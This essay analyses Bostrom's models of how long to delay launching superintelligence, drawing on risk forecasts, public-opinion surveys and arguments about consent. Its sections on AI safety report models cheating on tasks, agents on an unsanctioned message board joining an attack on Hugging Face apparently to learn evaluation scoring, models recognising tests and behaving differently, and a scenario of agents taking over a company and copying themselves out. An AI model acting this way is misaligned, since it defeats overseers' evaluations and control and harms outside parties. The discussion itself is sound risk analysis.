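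If cryonics worked, it would justify a longer wait before launching superintelligence. In Bostrom's basic model, with a launch risk that starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait would grow from eight months to about seven years if everyone who died during the wait had a 50% chance of revival after a successful launch. So few people use cryonics today that it makes no practical difference to when the world should launch.

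### The old, the sick and the poor

People differ widely from the average, so the next table applies the basic model to individuals, again with a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year. The death rates are rough figures for a rich country, and each person's death rate doubles every eight years.

| Person | Yearly chance of dying now | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40-year-old | 0.2% | 13 years | 5% |
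| 60-year-old | 1% | 5 years | 12% |
| 80-year-old | 5% | None | 20% |

An 80-year-old would have good selfish reasons to want superintelligence launched sooner than a 40-year-old would, even if they agreed on every fact about AI. Bostrom adds that people who are sick, poor or miserable should also prefer an earlier date, because they have less to lose and more to gain. He doesn't expect everyone's stated wishes to follow this pattern, since people hold different beliefs about AI and care about their families.

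Poor people have a less clear interest in speed than old people do. Africa has a lower yearly death rate than Europe (7.5 per 1,000 against 11.4 in INED's table), even though life expectancy is 64 in Africa and 80 in Europe. This is because only 4% of Africans are 65 or older, compared with 21% of Europeans. A year's delay would therefore see a larger share of Europeans die. Bostrom replies that people in poor countries still have fewer years left on average, even after allowing for their youth. But if new treatments took 20 years longer to reach them, as older ones often have, many would gain little from a launch a year or two earlier, while facing the risk of extinction as soon as everyone else. Poor people would have a stronger interest in speed if superintelligence also made them much richer.

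### Priority to the worse off

Many people think that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is badly off. Philosophers call this view prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that it favors an earlier launch than his main models do, because the old and the sick are badly off and can't wait for better odds.

Whether old people are badly off depends on whether one counts the years they have left or the years they have lived. An 85-year-old has few years left but has already lived far longer than a child. Bostrom rejects the idea that past years weaken a person's claim. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 without treatment, and a single dose that would let one of them live to 50. The 10-year-old doesn't seem to have a stronger claim to it just because he has lived fewer years.

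Comparing whole lives is more plausible. Bostrom suggests that in rich countries, people now around 80 have the shortest expected total lives, because centenarians have already lived longer and children can expect decades of medical progress. Giving priority to people with shorter total lives would then favor an earlier launch. In poor countries the result is unclear, because many children die very young.

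This argument ranks people by how long they would live without superintelligence, but a failed launch would change that ranking. The world's median age is a little over 30, so if a failed launch killed everyone tomorrow, about half of all people would die younger than that. They would be far worse off than anyone who dies at 80 while waiting for superintelligence. A prioritarian who looks at how people's lives turn out should give these early deaths great weight, and might prefer a later launch than Bostrom's main models recommend.

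### A full life at seventy

Bostrom also considers the view that a life is like a cup, full at about age 70. On this view, dying earlier is a misfortune, but living much longer adds little. The view favors a considerably later launch because it removes most of the value of very long lives and gives priority to the young, who could lose their chance at a full life in a catastrophe.

At present death rates, a newborn has a 70% chance of reaching 70, according to Ashwin and colleagues. If reaching that age were all that mattered, and a successful launch of superintelligence guaranteed it, the highest acceptable risk in a choice between launching now and never launching would be 30%. The limit would be 19% in high-income countries, where 81% of newborns would reach 70 at present death rates, and 43% in low-income countries, where 57% would.

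Bostrom thinks the view confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it, which superintelligence might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The people who made decisions on their behalf underestimated how much the patients wanted to live. Patients still alive a year later were willing to give up even less.

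That is good evidence that life after 80 is valuable to the people living it, even in poor health. Someone could accept this and still think that a single dose should go to a 20-year-old rather than an 85-year-old, because the older patient has already had a fair share of life. Bostrom observes that a fair share depends on how long people normally live, so if people routinely lived to 500, an 85-year-old would have had only a small part of one.

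## Evidence on how much risk a delay removes

Statisticians know the number of deaths each year to within a few million. The benefit of a delay is far less certain, because it depends on the probability of catastrophe and on how fast waiting lowers it. Estimates of that probability range from well under 1% to near certainty, and nobody has measured how fast it falls.

### What experts think the risk is

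The best-known surveys predate 2025, so respondents had not seen AI agents complete work that takes a skilled person a day. In a 2014 survey, experts gave an average probability of 18% that human-level AI would lead to an existential catastrophe. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently and severely disempowered. The mean was 16%, because a minority gave much higher numbers.

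When the same survey asked how likely those outcomes were to result from a failure to control AI, the median rose to 10%. This narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it, so many of the researchers probably had no settled number in mind.

Superforecasters, who have unusually good records on ordinary questions about politics and economics, were much less worried. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% for AI experts. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but their estimates hardly converged.

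The most prominent recent warning came from Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI from human feedback and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. In lectures in Toronto that November, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals control what happens on Earth, and even a president would be as powerless to stop them as a private citizen would be to stop the US military (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). He also told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them, according to *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs 2026).

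Christiano gave numbers a few days later in *Paul Christiano*, an interview with the podcaster Patel (2026), where he spoke for himself and not for OpenAI's board. He thought a takeover in the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". If developers went ahead at full speed, he put the risk at significantly more than 10%, and the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. If only a superintelligence could take over, those two figures imply a takeover risk of more than 30% if one is built. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, sums up the message as a 50% chance of disaster at full speed.

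In the timing models, the catastrophe kills everyone. Christiano thinks a takeover is reasonably likely to kill many people, but he doesn't say it would kill everyone. The surveys also combine extinction with disempowerment. Someone who counts only deaths should therefore use a somewhat lower number than these estimates, while a total utilitarian could count permanent disempowerment as nearly as bad as extinction.

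Such numbers are good evidence that informed people take the danger seriously, but poor evidence of its size, because nobody can check a forecaster's record on human extinction. A forecast for 2100 also includes guesses about when superintelligence will arrive and how careful people will be. The models instead use the chance that a launch on a particular date would kill everyone, and the same chance for later dates. None of these surveys asked researchers about launches in different years, such as 2027, 2032 and 2042. Their answers would have implied a rate of safety progress.

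### Extinction from other causes

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) gives widely used estimates of the existential risk from sources other than AI. Like most such estimates, they include unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction.

| Cause | Chance this century |
|---|---|
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural dangers | 1 in 10,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
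| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made dangers | 1 in 50 |
| Human-made dangers that nobody has foreseen | 1 in 30 |

Together these come to about 8.7% over the century, or 0.09% a year. Nearly all of that comes from the last three rows, where there is hardly any record. The superforecasters were again more optimistic. They put the chance of extinction from all causes by 2100 at 1%, which leaves less than 0.01% a year for everything except AI.

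If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, a total utilitarian should wait about 30 years using Ord's estimate and more than 50 using the superforecasters'. The difference matters little to people who care only about those alive now, because even Ord's estimate is about an eighth of the ordinary death rate.

### Is AI getting safer?

Some kinds of measured misbehavior have become less common. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that its new Claude 4 models were 65% less likely than the previous model to use shortcuts or loopholes on tasks where models often cheat.

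A lower rate of cheating doesn't necessarily mean less danger. If the rate falls by 65% while the number of tasks grows tenfold, cheating happens three and a half times as often. A more capable model can also do more damage each time. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were far more capable than the models of early 2025. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored.

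In November, Christiano described the previous three to six months as "extremely alarming" and said events looked roughly as he would expect shortly before something really bad happened. But developers learn from such failures, and OpenAI had slowed its training and moved resources to safety that summer. An incident can therefore raise estimates of the present risk and speed up the work that reduces it.

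Falling cheating rates can also mislead because a model that cheats less in tests may be safer, or may just be better at recognizing them. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's warning that AI systems can recognize a test and are already adjusting their behavior to suit the evaluator.

Christiano expects better grading and fixes for cheating to help for the next few generations of models, but he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. He hopes that AI systems will work out a solution as they improve.

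No one has converted this evidence into an estimate of how much the probability of catastrophe falls each year. That would require knowing how cheating on a coding task relates to the chance that a superintelligence kills everyone, and there is no superintelligence to collect data from. Bostrom's rates of 1%, 10% and 50% a year are assumptions, and the evidence can't yet show which is closest to the truth.

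### How fast capability is growing

Capability is easier to measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, November 2026) tracks models' "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. On METR's mostly software tasks, the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

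AI is also speeding up the research that improves it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed study of this, although Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the assessment's central estimate is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Nobody has published a similar figure for safety research.

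If AI sped up safety and capability research equally, safety research would not fall behind, but METR's tests give some reason to doubt that it will. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, but no computer can check whether a safety argument is sound. AI may therefore speed up capability research first, though models could catch up on tasks that need judgment.

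Rapid progress also leaves less time for safety work before superintelligence. If researchers remove 5% of the remaining risk each year, ten years of work removes about 40%. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, wrote that if AI's acceleration of AI research compounds, simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Others expect it to take longer. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than a 50% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, while Ege Erdil gives about 20% and doesn't expect full automation until around 2040.

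### Why Bostrom would pause at the end

In Bostrom's basic model, safety improves at the same rate every year. In his staged model, he instead assumes a burst of progress once researchers can study the finished system. They can then build oversight for that system and use its abilities in their research. These gains shrink as researchers use up the best ideas.

The table shows how much risk would be left after each stage at the rates he assumes.

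| Time after the system is ready | Yearly fall in risk | Risk left, from 20% | Risk left, from 50% | Risk left, from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 3.6 months | 70% | 14% | 35% | 56% |
| Next year | 25% | 10% | 26% | 42% |
| Next five years | 5% | 8% | 20% | 32% |

After that, the risk falls by 2% a year, so halving it takes 34 years. Bostrom uses the slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth" for fast development followed by a short pause.

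If the system is ready today and the risk starts at 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years, which ends with the second stage. Waiting another year would reduce the risk by 1.3 percentage points. At the model's death rate of 2.5%, deaths during that year would lower people's average chance of surviving the launch by 1.8 points, so the wait would not be worthwhile. At the actual death rate of 0.76%, deaths would lower it by 0.6 points. If impatience and a better life after launch are left out, people should then wait through the third stage too, and the best pause would be 6.3 years.

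A total utilitarian would wait much longer. If the background extinction risk is 0.1% a year and the starting risk is 50%, the best pause in the staged model is about 78 years. The advice to pause only briefly before launch therefore depends on counting only people alive now and on the assumed burst of safety progress.

"Swift to harbor" can also mean speeding up development. Suppose that superintelligence would normally be ready in ten years, and that the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year until then. If people could have the system today, the best choice in Bostrom's model would be to take it, pause for 1.3 years, and launch at a risk of 26%. On the ordinary schedule, they would launch after 11.3 years at a risk of about 16%.

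At a death rate of 2.5%, the fast schedule gives people a 72% chance of living through a successful launch, compared with 64% on the slow one. At the actual death rate, the chances are 73% on the fast schedule and 77% on the slow one. A preference for having a better life sooner could still favor the fast schedule, but it no longer leads to fewer deaths than the slow one.

### Letting tests decide

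In the models so far, people know how dangerous the system is. In another version, they know only that its risk of causing a catastrophe when it becomes ready is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. They run a safety test every time research has cut the risk by another fifth. The chance of failing a test equals the risk at that moment, so a system with a 40% risk fails 40% of the time. After each result, people revise their estimate and decide whether to launch or keep working.

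The first test comes about two months after the system is ready. By then, the average estimate of the risk has fallen from 50% to 40%. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, a pass lowers the estimate to 24% and a failure raises it to 64%. In the main case, more tests follow at about seven months, 20 months and six years.

The best policy for a system that is ready today makes people wait an average of 1.4 years if the system's true starting risk is 1%, 4.9 years if it is 50% and 8.9 years if it is 99%. Compared with the best fixed pause, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to about five and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If the third stage brings 10% progress a year instead of 5%, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 but raises the average risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. In that case, people gain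 more from launching the safer systems early than they lose from the extra risk.

The approach is sensible, since no date chosen in advance can be right for both a safe system and a dangerous one. But the model assumes that dangerous systems fail tests more often than safe ones. If a dangerous system can recognize tests and behave well in them, passing is much weaker evidence of safety. In the extreme case where every system passes, the estimate should stay at 40% after the first test, and anyone who lowered it to 24% would launch too soon. The Hugging Face agents' interest in how the evaluation was scored makes this a practical worry. Bostrom adds that tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

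### Whether anyone could hold back a finished system

A developer that stops alone can wait only as long as its lead lasts. Bostrom says current leads are a few months. A lead of about four months would cover the first stage, cutting a 50% risk to 35%, but competitors would catch up long before the second stage ended. He thinks the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centers were idle. Without such an agreement, even his 1.3-year pause may not be possible.

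Amodei has proposed shorter and more frequent stops. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) describes a waiting period of perhaps 60 days before a company may use a new model to train its successor. Patel would start this period only when the company releases the model to the public, arguing that a model too dangerous to release is certainly too dangerous to use for building the next one. Sixty days is a little over half of METR's doubling time. A 60-day delay would cut a 50% risk to 41% at the first-stage rate in Bostrom's model.

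Christiano doubts that a company could safely hold a superintelligence. If developers built one and then delayed its release, he thinks there is a good chance that someone would steal it or the methods behind it. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of the companies' work on algorithms (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He therefore wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms now, until they fix their security, which could take six to 12 months. He admits that few people share this view. His proposal nearly reverses Bostrom's advice, because the delay would come before the dangerous system exists.

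A system might also escape without being stolen. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) describes a scenario from Christiano's interview in which a group of agents inside a company gains control of it and copies itself to the outside world, without the company ever deciding to launch anything.

Bostrom's staged model doesn't include any extinction risk from holding the finished system during the pause before launch. Adding this risk brings the person-affecting and impersonal views closer together. Suppose the starting risk is 50%, holding the system carries a 1.8% chance of extinction each year, and a successful launch would end that danger. A total utilitarian should then launch after 1.3 years, as on the person-affecting view, instead of after 78. But if the danger begins when the system is built, a total utilitarian has a strong reason to delay building it, even though safety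 research may go more slowly before the system exists.

A badly designed pause may remove little risk. Bostrom warns that rules could create paperwork without improving safety, or drive the work to less careful developers and secret programs. A pause that starts too early could seem pointless and make people less willing to stop later. He also fears that a temporary pause could become permanent. Katja Grace, who led the AI Impacts survey, calls that risk low in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), because people are unlikely to forget about a technology with such large benefits. She may be right, but a pause that ends on time still has to stop the dangerous work while it lasts. If half of that work moved elsewhere and continued at full speed, much of the danger would remain even though the world had given up some of the benefits of AI.

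## Surveys of what people value, and the question of consent

A failed launch would kill people who had no say in it, and a long delay could deprive others of centuries of life. Companies and governments will probably decide, but what everyone else wants ought to count. Few people have a settled opinion about person-affecting ethics, so psychologists have asked simpler questions, such as how bad extinction would be and whether an extra happy person makes the world better.

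### How bad people think extinction would be

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) presented a version of Parfit's comparison of the two wars to 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States and 196 students at Oxford. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. The researchers used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make humanity's recovery seem plausible.

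Most participants ranked no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst. They then said whether the difference was greater between no deaths and 80% of people dying, or between 80% and 100% dying. Choosing the second difference counted as finding extinction uniquely bad. Different groups saw different versions of the question.

| Version of the question | British public | American public | Oxford students |
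|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | Not asked |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | Not asked |
| With a reminder about the long-term future | 50% | 39% | Not asked |
| Survivors' descendants enjoy a very long utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% |

The percentages leave out anyone who ranked the outcomes in another order, including about a third of the Oxford students who saw the plain version.

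In the plain version, most people answered roughly as a person-affecting view predicts. They thought preventing the first 6.6 billion deaths mattered more than preventing the last 1.6 billion and saving humanity's future as well. They may still have given the future some weight. Someone could think the end of humanity was as bad as four billion extra deaths and still give the majority's answer, because the two steps differ by about five billion deaths.

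Even five billion extra deaths would lengthen the acceptable delay only modestly. In the simple calculation, one percentage point of extinction risk would be worth about 25 months of delay instead of 16. Taken literally, the majority's answer is therefore much closer to the person-affecting figure than to Bostrom's ten million years.

But the share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad doubled when Schubert and colleagues reminded them that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived, and none if nobody did. The researchers conclude that people partly neglect the long-term consequences. This is plausible, though telling participants what to "remember to consider" also hints at the answer the researchers have in mind. A balanced reminder for a vote on superintelligence would also include the people who would die during a delay.

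The utopia version described a future without war, crime or depression. Advocates of superintelligence hope for a similar future, so anyone who believes them has more reason to think extinction uniquely bad.

The sterility version resembles Habryka's case of universal infertility. Most participants ranked universal sterility as the worst outcome, but fewer than half thought the step from 80% to 100% sterility was the greater of the two steps.

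The researchers also surveyed 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Among those who saw the plain version and gave the usual ranking, 86% found extinction uniquely bad. The question therefore measures a view that matters to how people spend their time, although most of this group had probably heard the argument before.

### Preventing extinction as a priority

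*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies run in the United States and China between 2022 and 2024. About two-thirds of those asked in each country said it would be bad if humanity went extinct within a century, and most of the others thought it would be neither good nor bad.

When 251 Americans ranked eight goals for society, they put preventing extinction sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transportation and car crashes.

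Counting only living people would explain part of this ranking, but not why law and order came above extinction. The median American in the study put the chance of extinction within a century at 5%, or about four million expected deaths a year at today's population. That is far fewer than the 62 million people who already die each year, mostly from disease, but well above the roughly one million who die on the roads.

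Other answers are hard to reconcile with either view, or with each other. When asked a question that mentioned no competing goals, 63% of another American sample agreed that reducing extinction risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. But when the researchers asked how likely extinction would have to be for preventing it to be the highest priority, the median answer was 30%, six times the group's median estimate of the risk. The median participant also wanted the world to spend 11% of its income on preventing extinction, about what it spends on healthcare.

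Coleman and colleagues tried to change people's priorities and failed. In one experiment, half of 1,000 Americans first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million. This lowered how likely human extinction had to be before they would make preventing it the top priority, from 20% to 9.5%. But when they had to divide limited resources between preventing extinction and issues such as healthcare, they gave no more to preventing extinction than the other half did.

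In another experiment, participants took a short course in expected value. Most could do the calculations afterward, but their priorities didn't change either. Both of Bostrom's arguments about delay multiply stakes by probabilities, and ordinary people don't seem to set their priorities that way.

Participants in the study were also asked why extinction would be bad. They gave most weight to the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who died. Only the pain concerns living people's well-being, so Bostrom's 2026 models leave out two of these three reasons. This supports Kulveit's complaint that the models omit much of what living people care about.

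### Whether new happy people count

In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) tested Narveson's claim that we are neutral about making happy people. They asked 157 Americans to imagine a world of a million people whose lives were neither happy nor unhappy, and to judge the effect of adding one person. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant no change, adding an extremely happy person scored 5.1 on average and adding an extremely unhappy one scored 3.1.

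On average, participants thought a new happy life was about as good as a new miserable life was bad. This fits total utilitarianism better than Narveson's view or the asymmetry, on which only new misery counts. The researchers had expected misery to weigh more. In a separate experiment about existing populations, misery did weigh more. Participants wanted about 62% of people to be happy before they would call a world better than nothing, even when the happiness and misery were equally intense.

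The result for new people may not be robust. The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, asked Stijn Bruers to assess it. Bruers had only weak confidence in the result and expected people's answers to depend on which populations they could choose between.

Earlier surveys give some support to that doubt. When Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was 4.5 out of 7, close to neutral. The economist Dean Spears found that only 35% of participants preferred a larger population with good lives to a smaller one with good lives. Some of his participants worried about overpopulation, but people would be unlikely to worry about that when asked about one extra person in a world of a million.

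Even a small value placed on new lives could justify a long delay if people multiplied it by the number of lives at stake. If each future person counted for a thousandth as much as someone alive now, 10¹⁴ future people would count for as much as 100 billion living people, and removing one percentage point of risk would be worth a delay of about 17 years. But liking the idea of one more happy person doesn't commit anyone to this multiplication, and the failed lesson in expected value suggests that many people would resist it.

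### How long people want to live

The main reward in Bostrom's models is a life of about 1,400 years. In 2013 the Pew Research Center asked American adults about treatments that would slow ageing and let the average person live to at least 120. Most (56%) said they wouldn't want the treatments and 38% said they would, although about two-thirds thought most other people would want them. Philosophers were more evenly split in the 2020 PhilPapers survey, where 45% leaned toward choosing immortality and 41% leaned against it.

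People may answer differently when the choice is real. Bostrom cites hospital patients over 80 who placed a high value on their remaining time. A healthy 35-year-old who tells a pollster that 90 years is enough may want more at 89. Barnett expects that most people would pay a great deal for anti-ageing treatments once they worked.

Häggström imagines asking the average person what risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He doubts that many would name even 1%, and thinks they would be more likely to dismiss the question as absurd. He is probably right, but people would be reacting partly to the strangeness of living to 1,000. They might accept a higher risk for the prospect of curing a parent's dementia.

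### Polls on the speed of AI

In polls, most Americans want AI developers to be careful. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll of 2,000 adults, 64% said superhuman AI should not be developed until it is provably safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% favored fast, unregulated development. The institute campaigns for a prohibition, but other pollsters got similar results. In a Gallup survey the same year, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules.

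An Axios Harris poll, also from 2025, came closer to measuring views on the trade-off between safety and medicine. It found that 77% of Americans wanted companies to work slowly and get AI right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. But "breakthroughs" could include both cancer cures and better phones, and respondents who wanted caution may have been thinking of fraud or lost jobs rather than extinction.

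None of these three questions asks respondents to weigh deaths during a delay against the chance of a catastrophe. A better question would give both numbers. For example, it could ask people to choose between launching superintelligence now, with a 20% chance that it kills everyone, and waiting ten years for that chance to fall to 7%, during which about 620 million people would die. The polls show broad support for caution, but not how many deaths people would accept for it.

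### What behavior shows

Barnett thinks people's behavior is better evidence of what they value than their survey answers are. In the discussion of Bostrom's 2026 paper, he argued that if people cared strongly about the long-term future, they would save more and have more children. He added that nearly all political debate is about people alive now, and that emissions keep rising despite decades of argument about the climate. He also cited Schubert and colleagues' finding that most people don't consider extinction uniquely bad. He accepts that people have some concern for humanity's future, but doubts that it outweighs their fear of Alzheimer's disease or of losing their parents.

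Habryka thinks the concern is strong, though not very coherent. He thinks governments neglect the distant future mainly because they can't predict it, and that extinction is an exception because anyone can predict it would end the country. He even thinks officials regulate nuclear waste further into the future than their ability to predict justifies. Bostrom replied that governments may do future generations more harm than good, because they run up debts to pay for current consumption.

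Falling birth rates are the best of this evidence against total utilitarianism as a description of ordinary values, because few couples seem to feel they should create as many happy people as they can. They are much weaker evidence about how people view extinction, since a couple who stop at one child may care intensely about that child's future and may want humanity to continue with a smaller population.

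Public debt is harder to interpret. A government that borrows to pay for pensions leaves later taxpayers with the debt, but voters may expect those taxpayers to be richer than themselves. Climate policy is also hard to interpret, because each country pays for its own emissions cuts while the whole world shares the benefit, so people can fail to protect something they value highly. Nuclear waste rules are modest evidence for Habryka's view, since they show that governments will pay something to protect people who won't be born for centuries.

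Barnett's method also creates a problem for his own position. Governments spend very little on research into ageing itself, which by his method suggests that people don't much mind dying of old age. When a critic pointed this out, Barnett answered that much ordinary medicine slows ageing without being called ageing research, as do campaigns against smoking. That reply is fair, but someone defending concern for the future could just as well count arms control, pandemic preparation and the money parents spend on their children as evidence that people care about the future.

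People's spending and saving show what they will give up for a goal using the institutions available to them. Hardly anyone has had a clear opportunity to pay for a lower risk of extinction, so the fact that they haven't done so is weak evidence of how much they would pay.

### Who would have to agree

Even perfect knowledge of what people value wouldn't settle whether anyone may risk people's lives without their consent. Häggström argued for the importance of informed consent in his 2025 paper *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, and again in his reply to Bostrom. He concedes that requiring everyone's consent may be too much, since it would amount to a ban on superintelligence, but he thinks it reasonable to require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He called Bostrom's silence on the subject a sign of a "shockingly elitist mindset".

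Häggström expects some defenders of an early launch to say that people misunderstand their own interests. He doesn't reject all paternalism, but he rejects a version that offers people very long lives in exchange for a 95% chance that everyone dies.

Bostrom had answered a similar complaint from Kulveit. He wrote that one can analyze the consequences of different choices without deciding who ought to choose. He also thinks the processes that settle the matter will probably not be "morally optimal or maximally legitimate", so the practical question is how people who have some influence should use it.

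Bostrom is right that an analysis doesn't have to name the decision-maker, and voters would need estimates like his to give informed consent. But his comparison with surgery makes the lack of consent more of a problem. A surgeon may never operate on one patient because another agreed, whereas launching superintelligence would put everyone at risk. Even if two-thirds of the world agreed, about 2.7 billion people would face a danger they hadn't accepted.

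People who are dying now could object that they haven't agreed to a delay either. If a launch needs a majority, they could ask why a moratorium that may lead to their deaths doesn't need one too. One answer is that doctors need a patient's consent to operate but not to refrain from operating, and that no patient can demand a treatment that might kill the whole ward. This answer works well against a demand that companies build superintelligence faster, but less well when a government stops companies that are willing to build it, or when a developer holds back a finished system that would probably be safe.

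A vote between launching now and waiting would treat both complaints equally, since neither option would win by default. The dying would still lose if everyone else voted to wait, because fewer than 1% of the world's people die each year.

Self-interest alone could produce a long delay under majority rule. Half of the world's adults are younger than about 40. With rich-country death rates and a starting risk of 20%, the best wait for a 40-year-old in Bostrom's basic model was 13 years, and younger voters would prefer to wait longer. If everyone voted for the date that gave them the longest expected life, the wait would be roughly 13 years, compared with eight months when the model applies one average death rate to everyone. About 70% of today's 80-year-olds would die before the launch, and a majority vote would give their loss no extra weight, however large.

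Children would have no vote, although they have the most years to lose in a catastrophe. If parents voted on their behalf, the wait would be longer. At the world's median age of about 30, the same model gives a wait of 18 years and a risk of 3%. People who might be born later can't vote or consent, so a majority rule protects them only as far as living voters care about them.

Consent would also have to be informed, and people's judgments about extinction change easily. A few sentences about the long-term future doubled the share of Britons who found extinction uniquely bad. A campaign about the long-term future could therefore swing a close vote toward waiting, while one about dying parents could swing it against waiting.
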